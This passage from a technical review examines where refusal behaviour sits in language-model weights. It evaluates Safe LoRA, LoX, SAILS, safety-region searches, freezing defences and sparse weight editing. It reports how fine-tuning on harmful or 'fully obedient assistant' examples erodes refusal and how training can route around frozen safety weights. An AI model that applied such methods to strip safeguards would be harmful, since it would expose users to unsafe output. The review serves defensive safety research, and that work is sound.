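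Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by removing almost all of the update from the matrices it corrects. That would explain why the model trained only on harmful examples had almost the same harmfulness score as the original (1.055 against 1.058).

Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and has full rank, as weight differences nearly always do, this formula gives the identity matrix and shouldn't change the update. But harmfulness fell to 1.18, so V may have lacked full rank or rounding may have distorted the calculation.

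Ponkshe and colleagues similarly argue that constraining updates with the alignment difference limits how much the model changes without distinguishing good changes from bad. The summary experiment does look selective, since the model kept about 95% of its gain in summarising and lost most of the harmful behaviour. But this could come from the choice of matrices. One could test this by deleting the update entirely from the same 7 matrices. If that works equally well, Safe LoRA is a useful way to find where the damage is, but the safety subspace is unnecessary.

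*SafeMERGE* (2025) adds weak evidence in the same direction. When it applied Safe LoRA to Qwen2, most of the projections were the same whether the subspace came from the base model or from a model safety-tuned on 500 examples.

### Amplifying the alignment difference

Perin and colleagues used their few sufficient ranks to protect models before anyone fine-tunes them. Their method, LoX, adds an extra copy of the top k ranks of the alignment difference Δ, scaled by a factor α:

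W = W_base + Δ + α × (top k ranks of Δ)

The table shows attack success after further training for the Llama 2 model trained on the most safety data, with six ranks amplified.

| Further training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
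| 10 examples of a fully obedient assistant | 84% | 42% |

The last figure is an average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. In a Llama model trained on about a third as much safety data, LoX raised this attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. In Mistral, it lowered attack success after training on Alpaca only slightly, from 69% to 66%.

Amplifying all directions protected the model less than amplifying only some. With α set to 1, attack success after the obedient-assistant training was 47% when LoX amplified six directions, 7% with 100 and 85% with all of them. The choice of directions therefore matters, though a comparison with random directions amplified by the same amount would be stronger evidence.

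Perin and colleagues believe that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace. As evidence, they report that the share of the total weight difference in the top ten directions fell from 0.39 to 0.22 after training on mathematics. But the share would fall even if the safety part stayed intact, because training on mathematics adds changes elsewhere and increases the total.

The negative result from Ponkshe and colleagues is less of a problem for LoX than for Safe LoRA, because LoX only needs the amplified directions to make refusal more robust. It doesn't matter much if they do other things as well. Amplifying shared directions does have side effects, however. Before any further training, LoX lowered the Llama model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model's refusals could be as short as "No".

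### Starting training from safety directions

Wang, Ma and colleagues took their directions from activations in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (ACL, July 2026). Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept.

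SAILS finds the dictionary entries whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers, and combines their directions into a low-rank subspace. It then initializes the output side of a LoRA update with this subspace and trains the update on safe answers in the usual way.

| Model | Share of weights trained | Safe answers, ordinary LoRA | Safe answers, SAILS | Safe answers, developer's chat model |
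|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.24% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

On Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning all the weights gave only 92.2%. SAILS kept more general ability than ordinary LoRA in all three models. However, the ability tests use fixed answer options, so they would not show whether a model refuses harmless questions.

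Wang and colleagues also argue for the autoencoder on theoretical grounds. If safety involves r directions, the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe answers can recover only one of them, because it is a single vector, and the error is exactly √(r − 1). An ideal autoencoder can recover all r directions. The argument is correct, but the average difference is a very weak baseline for SAILS, since an ordinary SVD of the activations would also return more than one direction.

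SAILS doesn't require safety to stay in the chosen subspace. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty to keep the model's activations inside it, the smallest model's share of safe answers fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. The subspace also shifted during training. The results are therefore good evidence that these directions are a helpful place to start, but they don't show whether the finished model's safety lies there. Starting from the autoencoder's directions for an unrelated concept would show how much of the benefit depends on the directions being related to safety.

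*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues more directly that safety can be kept separate. It reports that training refusals with LoRA puts them in a low-rank subspace largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, more so than training on code or finance. Low-rank subspaces of a large space are nearly orthogonal by chance, so the difference between refusals and other subjects is more informative than the orthogonality itself. The refusals were also added through a small, separate update. As with BitFit, training may be able to confine a behaviour to a small part of the model even if ordinary alignment training spreads it more widely.

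## Whether repeated searches find the same safety weights

Every search for safety weights starts from a set of example requests. If the weights found are a property of the model, a different set of requests should lead to the same weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this for four published search methods and reports that the results from different sets agree only partly.

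### Three criteria for a safety region

Li and colleagues use "safety region" to mean a subset of weights that, when modified, changes how safely a model behaves, and propose three criteria for it. Reliability means that removing, rescaling or freezing the region changes the model's answers to harmful requests. Locality means that the change leaves the model's other abilities intact. Convergent identifiability means that searches with different safety datasets find the same region, even if each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

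Pruning studies already test the first two criteria, measuring reliability by attack success and locality by utility. But more than one region could pass both tests. Before this study, researchers had sometimes searched with several data samples but had not checked whether the resulting regions matched.

### Four searches, ten datasets

The four methods locate safety in units of different sizes. Wei and colleagues' method scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron scores neurons, defined as whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, by how much removing each one changes the model's internal activations. It keeps the neurons that rank near the top for every harmful request in the dataset. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter for safety and keeps the largest 20% of the adapter's weights. SafeLayer identifies a block of consecutive layers.

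For each of the first three methods, Li and colleagues took the dataset its inventors had used and added nine more of the same size, sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They mostly used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, extended from two regions to all ten. They divided the number of units found in every region by the number found in at least one. They then repeated the measurement after removing the units that also ranked high on ordinary instructions.

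| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After taking out ordinary-task units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | adapter weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | layer | no region found | no region found |

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results when Li and colleagues tested it. The first stage finds the middle layers where the model's activations on harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge. These were about the same layers whichever harmful dataset Li and colleagues used. The second stage chooses the exact block by rescaling candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues did not have the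 original code for counting refusals. Neither phrase matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama 2, although the judge agreed closely with a human rater. With new sets of questions, the Llama 2 refusal counts peaked at several different layers, so they did not identify a single block.

NLSR's result of 0.01, for Mistral, is probably the least informative. All ten of its datasets were large and came from the same collection, so differences in the data probably didn't cause the low result. An adapter's effect depends on the product of two matrices, and swapping two columns of one along with the matching rows of the other moves the large entries without changing the product. Two adapters could therefore do exactly the same thing but have few large entries in the same positions.

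### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose each region is a random share p of the weights. Two such regions have p² of all weights in common and cover 2p − p² between them, so their expected overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 1% this is 0.005. For ten regions it is

p¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

or about 10⁻¹⁹. In a model with 6.5 billion weights, the expected number of weights in all ten regions is less than one ten-billionth. Even with regions of 9%, the largest that Li and colleagues tried, it is about a quarter of one weight. The lowest SNIP overlap, 0.28, is therefore astronomically far above chance, and so is NLSR's 0.01.

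Low overlap scores are misleading too. They make the ten regions seem to share less than they do, because every weight that appears in only one region enlarges the total that the shared weights are divided by. If 80% of each region were common to all ten and the other 20% unique to it, the regions together would cover 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 times the size of one region. The overlap would be 0.8/2.8, or 0.29, which is the figure for SNIP on Llama 2 7B with regions of 1%.

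The common part could also be smaller if the remaining weights each appear in several regions. If ten regions are of equal size and their overlap is 0.29, all ten share between 31% and 80% of each region's weights. For Wanda's overlap of 0.57 on the same model, the range is 60% to 93%. Li and colleagues describe these overlaps as low to moderate. Both are far from the ideal value of 1, but a large set of weights could still be common to all the regions.

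This core may not have much to do with safety. Very large weights tend to score high on any text, so regions found with ten sets of cooking questions would probably also overlap far more than expected by chance. Regions found with ten harmless datasets would be a better baseline than random weights.

The figures in the last column of the table support this doubt. Removing the same random set of weights from all ten regions would leave the overlap about the same. But removing the ordinary-task weights cut it from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP on Llama 2 7B, and from 0.57 to 0.27 for Wanda. So the weights the searches agree on are disproportionately ones the model uses for everything. SafeNeuron's overlap falls the most, perhaps because a row or column that ranks near the top for every request is likely to be always active.

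### Agreement depends on the data

Li and colleagues added the datasets to SafeNeuron's search one at a time and found that the effect on the overlap depended on their order. When the original dataset came first, the overlap on Llama 3 8B seemed to level off, and adding the tenth dataset lowered it by only 3.3%, compared with 23.7% when the original dataset was added last. The other nine datasets came from one collection and were almost identical in meaning. Sampling repeatedly from one source can therefore make a region look stable when it is partly specific to that source.

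They then built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, with five kinds for SNIP and Wanda and twelve for SafeNeuron. For each pair of datasets, they compared how similar the requests were with how much the regions overlapped. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

The higher correlations rest on little data, because five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP on Llama 2 7B, these correlations were not statistically significant. If the effect is real, it isn't necessarily a search error. To refuse a question about drugs, the model must recognise the topic, and some of the weights it uses for that may play no part in refusing a question about hacking. Other weights could still be common to both, as Orgad and colleagues found for writing harmful answers.

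The random seed used in safety training seems to affect which weights a search finds much less than the search data does. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained five models with different seeds using SFT and DPO, and the safety neurons it identified overlapped by more than 95%. Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the requests, so their findings don't conflict with this result.

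### Noise and redundancy

Repeated searches would disagree somewhat even if the model had one well-defined safety region. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains why for searches that look for circuits, which are the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that carry out a task. Such a search scores each connection on each example, averages the scores over a limited number of examples, and keeps every connection above a cut-off. Small fluctuations in the average can therefore change whether a connection near the cut-off is kept. The same applies to weights, and 128 examples is a small sample.

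Better scoring can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for circuits using four samples of 1,000 examples from the same dataset. Circuits found with its new score overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with an established score, and usually more. They described the model's behaviour about as well.

Redundancy makes the cut-off problem worse. If 1,000 weights contribute equally to refusal but the region is limited to 500, the selection depends on noise. Two searches would then share about 250 of the 750 distinct weights they select between them, an overlap of 0.33, and both subsets would work equally well when tested. Similarly, Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model may take over when someone freezes a safety region.

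But interchangeable weights can't be the whole explanation. Ten searches of this kind would share only about one weight, an overlap of 0.001, whereas the overlap with SNIP and Wanda was at least 0.28. The results fit better with a mixture in which every search finds some of the same weights, while many others near the cut-off could replace one another.

In studies of circuits, different subsets seem to do the same job in some cases but not in others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), three search methods found largely different connections, with overlaps of 0.25 to 0.60. Yet circuits found with one group of inputs did not reliably perform better on that group than circuits found with another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight of an analyst's choices, such as the scoring rule and the size of the circuit. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same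 size, but their behaviour was almost uncorrelated.

Li and colleagues compared only the positions of the weights, so their experiment doesn't show whether the weights that differ between regions are substitutes for one another or mistakes. One could remove just the weights common to all ten regions, then remove an equal number that appear in only one or two, and compare the effects on refusal and utility. If the rarer weights mattered as much, redundancy would be the better explanation. If they hardly mattered, most of the disagreement would be noise.

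### Checking a search against a planted answer

Agreement between searches does not show that any of them is right, because a biased method would find the same wrong weights every time. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one method's results to grade another is circular. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that changing a behaviour by editing some location doesn't show that the behaviour was there. Researchers can avoid these problems by putting something into known weights and checking whether the search finds it.

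Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with facts. They used models trained on older text and 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the definition. They then tested whether five search methods could identify those neurons.

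The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when it could name as many as had been planted.

| Search method | GPT2-XL, 1% planted | GPT2-XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia 6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly all-or-nothing | 29.7 | 47.5 | 36.8 | 46.4 |
| Learned mask, gradual | 19.3 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Gradients summed along a path | 4.3 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 29.3 |
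| Removing one neuron at a time | 4.1 | 14.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Activation size × weight size | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All the methods did better than chance, but in these models even the best missed more than half of the planted neurons. Learned masks, the kind of search used to find the RoBERTa grafts, did best. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask is optimised for many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately.

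The weakest method overall scores a neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of its outgoing weights, much as Wanda scores single weights. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Wanda found the most stable regions. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a method's stability is not a good measure of its accuracy.

Poor agreement doesn't rule out a definite location either. If a fact is planted in a fixed set of neurons, two searches might each find 47.5% of that set. If their hits and misses are independent, the searches share only about 23% of their neurons, an overlap of 0.13, which is lower than the overlap between Li and colleagues' searches.

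The planted answer may be imperfect, because the model might memorise a sentence without using every neuron it was allowed to change. Chang and colleagues also tested text that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, by removing the neurons each method selected. The methods ranked in much the same order as in the planted test. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the best method lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorised texts. Accuracy often fell together on related texts, such as different postal addresses, so the model may store them in shared neurons.

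Boglioni and colleagues planted information in individual weights, which is closer to what SNIP and Wanda are used to find. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

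Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to erase the details of three groups. The models mostly stopped giving out the details, so a behavioural test alone would have missed that the methods had changed the wrong weights. Later attacks brought the information back. When they gave a simple gradient-based method the location of the information, it erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

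However, planting does not guarantee a clean separation. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models so that repeated stories could change only one set of MLP neurons and all other text could change only the remaining ones. Removing the neurons reserved for the repeated stories still made the model worse at predicting new text, and this effect grew as training went on. The two sets had come to depend on each other despite being trained on different text.

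These experiments planted facts and memorised text, not refusal. A similar test for safety should be possible, because models can learn many tasks when only a random 1% of their weights are trained. One could teach a base model to refuse by training only a known random subset of its weights, then run SNIP and Wanda on the trained model with several datasets. This would measure how much of the planted subset each search finds and how well the searches agree. But refusal also relies on abilities from pretraining, so a high score would be correct for some weights outside the planted subset.

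## Freezing or retraining only the located safety weights

Wei and colleagues tried to protect refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat during fine-tuning by freezing the few weights thought to carry it while training the rest of the model, but this mostly failed.

### Freezing up to two thirds of the model

They ranked the weights by safety score, froze the highest-scoring share and fine-tuned the rest on a few examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the attack success rate in normal use after fine-tuning.

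| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The weights whose removal had destroyed refusal all came from the top few per cent by safety score. Freezing 9.6% of the model should have protected all of them, but it did not change attack success. With 50 or 100 fine-tuning examples, even freezing two thirds of the model lowered attack success by only five or six percentage points.

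Freezing the safety weights helped preserve safety when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples. But freezing a large share of any model's weights slows its learning, and Wei and colleagues did not freeze random weights for comparison, so the benefit may not depend on which weights were frozen.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The idea comes from a study of GPT-2, in which training against toxic text left the parts that produce such text in place and taught the model to bypass them. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the invented network with two hidden units shows how it could work. That model refuses when A and B add up to at least 1. If both of their weights are frozen at 1, a harmful request always gives a sum of 2. Training can still raise the threshold to 3, or add a third unit that contributes −2. Either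 change removes the refusal without changing a frozen weight.

Freezing therefore preserves a weight's value but not its effect, which also depends on the input from earlier layers and how later layers process the output. With 67% of this model frozen, about 2.2 billion weights can still change, which leaves plenty of room for fine-tuning to bypass the frozen ones. Models can learn many tasks by training a random 1% of their weights. One could test this explanation by resetting groups of the unfrozen weights to their original values and seeing which resets restore the refusals.

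### Safety, utility, mixed and redundant units

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, report that freezing does work if one chooses whole units instead of single weights. Their hypothesis is that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between complying and refusing, which should take few units. A unit here is one hidden unit of an MLP block, or the equivalent channel in an attention block, together with the weights that feed it and leave it. Its score is

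(variance of its activation) × (sum of its squared outgoing weights)

A unit that is equally active on every sample scores zero, even if that activity is strong, whereas Wanda would give high scores to the outgoing weights of a strongly active unit like this.

Li and Kim computed this score separately on refusals and ordinary answers. Units with low scores on both are redundant. Those that score much higher on refusals are safety units, those that score much higher on ordinary answers are utility units, and the rest are mixed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% of the units were safety units and about 71% were mixed.

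Removing the safety units raised attack success from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, but only from 3% to 19% with one. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 58.3% to 56.9%, and perplexity rose from 6.5 to 6.8, so the pruned model could still write coherently. This is cleaner evidence than Wei and colleagues had that safety behaviour can be separated from general ability.

For the freezing test, Li and Kim fine-tuned models on Alpaca, Dolly (a similar dataset from Databricks) or the GSM8K mathematics problems. They froze either the safety units and the highest-ranked mixed units, about 7% of Llama 2, or all the safety and mixed units, about 72%. They trained the frozen models for twice as long, which brought their training loss level with or below that of the unprotected models, so slower learning can't explain the results. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that led to an answer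 a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model and training data | Before | No freezing | Safety and top mixed units frozen | All safety and mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
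| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% |

In Llama 2, the smaller freeze prevented about 40% of the rise in unsafe answers. It prevented only 9% to 29% in the other two models, where fine-tuning did more damage. Even freezing all the safety and mixed units left at least about two thirds of the damage in those models. The comparison puts Llama 3 at a slight disadvantage, because Li and Kim had limited computing power and froze units in only the first 12 of its 32 layers.

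The AdvBench results look better but are less informative. In Llama 2, freezing about 7% of the units reduced the attack success rate after Alpaca training from 5.3% to 3.0%, or from about 28 requests to 15. The original model's attack success rate of 0.19% is one request in 520, so the test must have used all of AdvBench, including the 420 requests Li and Kim used to score the units.

Freezing the located units could protect safety because they are the right units to freeze, or only because less of the model is trained. Li and Kim argue that the choice of units matters, because LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did. This evidence is inconclusive, since a LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix. Freezing the same number of random units would be a better test.

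Li and Kim's comparisons with other searches suggest that the choice of units matters somewhat, although quite different choices give much of the same protection. Freezing 6.3% of Llama 2, chosen by a search similar to SafeNeuron, left 12.4% unsafe answers on HEx-PHI after Alpaca training, against 12.1% for Li and Kim's own selection. Their selection had a clearer advantage on AdvBench. Freezing nine whole layers, or 28% of the weights, also left 12.1% on HEx-PHI, but freezing the same share by Li and Kim's ranking left 8.2%.

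Li and Kim also suggest that refusal is fragile because fine-tuning repurposes safety units for the new task. After fine-tuning on Dolly, more than 65% of Llama 2's safety units had moved to another category. Some of this movement may be noise, because the categories depend on cut-offs in a ranking, and repeated searches often classify weights near a cut-off differently.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

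Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, froze even more of the model. They scored each weight θ_i by

|σ_i × ∂S/∂θ_i|

where S is the average safety of the model's own answers to harmful requests, as rated by a second model. The factor σ_i is a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight is likely to move. A single weight has only one value, so σ_i presumably describes the spread of values in the weight's matrix. Unlike SNIP, the score estimates the effect of a typical change instead of removal, so even a weight close to zero can rank high.

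A model's answer consists of separate tokens and can't change gradually, so the slope ∂S/∂θ_i can't be computed from it directly. Qi and colleagues therefore replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which changes smoothly with the model's weights.

The scores were tested by adding random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 15% to 59%. Noise in the 1% ranked highest by SNIP raised it only to 38%, and noise in a random 1% had almost no effect. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted only those that fully carried out the harmful request, so gibberish could not inflate the success rate.

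They then fine-tuned three chat models for 1,000 steps on mathematics, news classification or medical questions, training only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. For comparison, they trained a random 10% instead. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with the low-scoring weights and to 77.8% with the random ones. But HarmBench attack success rose from 15.0% to 26.1% with the random weights and only to 15.6% with the low-scoring ones.

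The other models and tasks gave similar results. Training the low-scoring weights raised attack success by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised. Qi and colleagues' summary that the loss stays within 1% is roughly right for HarmBench but not for WildJailbreak. Training randomly chosen weights raised attack success by 9 to 11 points on HarmBench and by 15 to 18 on WildJailbreak.

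This is the strongest evidence that knowing the location helps, because both versions train the same number of weights and learn the task about equally well. But 90% of the model was frozen, so the result doesn't show that protecting a small set is enough. Anyone who has the weights can also unfreeze them, so freezing works only while the defender controls the training, as a company does when customers fine-tune its model through an online service.

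### Whether the tests match

None of the successful defences was tested against an attack as damaging as Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning. The table compares the tests. In its last row, the unprotected model is the one in which a random 10% of the weights were trained.

| Test | Model | Weights or units frozen | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples | Llama 2 7B | 67% | 94% | 89% |
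| Li and Kim, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | about 7% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Li and Kim, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | about 72% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 26.1% | 15.6% |

The first three rows use the same model, the same source of training data and the same kind of scoring, which checks answers to AdvBench requests for refusal phrases. Yet unprotected fine-tuning raised attack success to 94% in Wei and colleagues' study and to 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Li and Kim's unprotected model withstood fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca dataset of 52,000 examples almost as well as their protected one. That result therefore gives little support to their claim that their method is far more robust than Wei and colleagues' freeze, which failed against 50 examples. Other training settings, perhaps the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, must matter more than the number of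 examples.

The tests by Qi and colleagues differ in model, data and judge, which rules out a direct comparison. Their training data were also narrow and harmless, and even the random version did moderate damage. A fair test would repeat Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning with the units or weights from the later studies, and with random sets of the same size.

### Teaching refusal through chosen weights

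Locating the safety weights could also show which weights to train in a model that doesn't yet refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues trained only the top 1% of weights by their score in three base models without safety training, for 100 steps on 800 examples. The table shows attack success on HarmBench after training on plain refusals.

| Model | Before | Random 1% trained | Top 1% trained | All weights trained |
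|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 10.1% for the 14B Qwen model and 9.1% for Llama, so the exact figures are uncertain, but attack success fell by at least 65% of its starting value across all the models, both test sets and both kinds of training data. Training all the weights was slightly more effective but reduced general ability, while training the top 1% left scores on mathematics, general knowledge and programming almost unchanged.

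The comparison with random weights is less convincing here. Qi and colleagues apparently used the same learning rate for both sets, but small random subsets need much larger steps, as Xu and Zhang found. The result shows that the top-scoring weights learn refusal faster at this learning rate, not that other weights can't learn it.

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) used location to decide which weights to leave out of safety training. Before training, they mapped how strongly safety and general ability conflict in each attention head, and how sensitive the model is to changes in that head. They found that most of the loss of general ability came from updating a small group of high-conflict heads. Skipping those heads considerably reduced this loss without making the model less safe.

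### Editing weights to carry refusal across languages

Chat models often refuse more reliably in English than in languages with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to close this gap without any training. They looked for MLP neurons whose activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and changed only the incoming weights of those neurons. The change ΔW minimises

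‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm and X_safe hold the neurons' inputs on harmful and harmless requests. D is the gap between the neurons' current activations on harmful requests and their activations on the same requests in English. The first term closes that gap, the second discourages changes on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues also limited the rank of ΔW and solved for it directly with linear algebra.

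For example, a neuron might have one input and a gap of 2, with γ = 1 and λ close to 0. If harmful requests give an input of 1 and harmless ones give 0, the best change is 2, which closes the gap. If harmless requests also give an input of 1, the formula becomes (ΔW − 2)² + ΔW², and the best change is only 1. The method can fully correct a harmful request only if its inputs differ from those of harmless requests.

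In Llama 3.2 1B, the average attack success rate across eight languages fell from 28.3% to 17.5%. The number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests fell from 149 to 81 in Japanese and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. In Qwen2.5 7B, the number of unsafe answers fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew, and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed.

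When Liang and colleagues chose the neurons with another published method, based on probes, attack success against the Llama model fell further, to 14.9%. The edit's effect evidently doesn't depend on their own method of finding safety neurons. Editing an equal number of random MLP neurons would test whether the effect requires choosing safety neurons.

### Location as a guide to editing

Research on how models recall facts gives a reason to doubt that locating something in a model shows where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing. To find where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, an experimenter adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to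 hold the fact, so it looks like the natural place to edit it.

Hase and colleagues edited many facts at different layers, mainly in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact. Edit success was almost unrelated to the tracing result. Some layers were good places to edit nearly any fact, including facts that tracing had located elsewhere. The tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of an edit's success once the edited layer was known. Changing the goal, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, made little difference. The main exception was a task designed to resemble tracing, where the relation was stronger but still weak.

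Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer added. Editing can therefore work in layers other than those where tracing finds the activations that carry a fact in the intact model.

Wei and colleagues' freezing test fits this pattern. The weights they located were necessary for refusal in the finished model, but fine-tuning could remove refusal by changing other weights. Liang and colleagues' result also fits, because a different set of neurons worked at least as well as the set they had located.

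Qi and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because their score estimates how much changing a weight would affect safety. This is much closer to what a defender needs to know than where refusal happens in the intact model. But the score is a slope, so it is reliable only for small changes, and fine-tuning that destroys refusal may change the weights too much for the score to remain useful. A safety version of Hase and colleagues' experiment would freeze many sets of weights with different scores, fine-tune the model enough to destroy refusal when nothing is frozen, and check whether the scores predict how much refusal remains.

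## How changes to few weights relate to changes across activations

### How far one weight reaches

Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight by 0.1, and the input to that weight is 3 at some token. The output that weight feeds into rises by 0.3. If the next matrix multiplies that output by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to compute its first three outputs, those change by 0.15, −0.06 and 0.03. A matrix with 4,096 outputs has 4,096 such multipliers, one for each output, so nearly all its outputs change. The same happens at every token where the input to the changed weight isn't zero. If that input is −1 at the next token, the three outputs change by −0.05, 0.02 and −0.01.

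The shifts at the two tokens are multiples of one fixed vector, so the change is simple even though it is widespread. Later layers gradually break this pattern, because the effect of a non-linear function depends on what else is in the residual stream.

A widespread shift can also be tiny, so counting changed activations is about as uninformative as counting changed weights. If 4,096 activations have a typical size of 1, their vector has a length of about 64, and a shift of 0.3 in one of them is less than 0.5% of that length.

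Changing a LayerNorm weight has a wider effect, because it is equivalent to rescaling thousands of weights in every matrix applied to the LayerNorm's output. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the LayerNorm before the attention block feeds the query, key and value matrices, so changing one of its weights is equivalent to rescaling 12,288 of theirs.

### How many weights one direction takes

A very simple change in activations can in turn require changing billions of weights. Suppose we want a model never to represent anything along one direction r of the residual stream, where r has length 1. Every matrix W that writes to the stream must lose the part of its output that lies along r:

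W′ = W − r rᵀ W

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), then the part to subtract, rrᵀW, has rows (1.8, 0.72) and (2.4, 0.96). Subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 1.28) and (0.6, −0.96). All four entries change, although the change has rank one.

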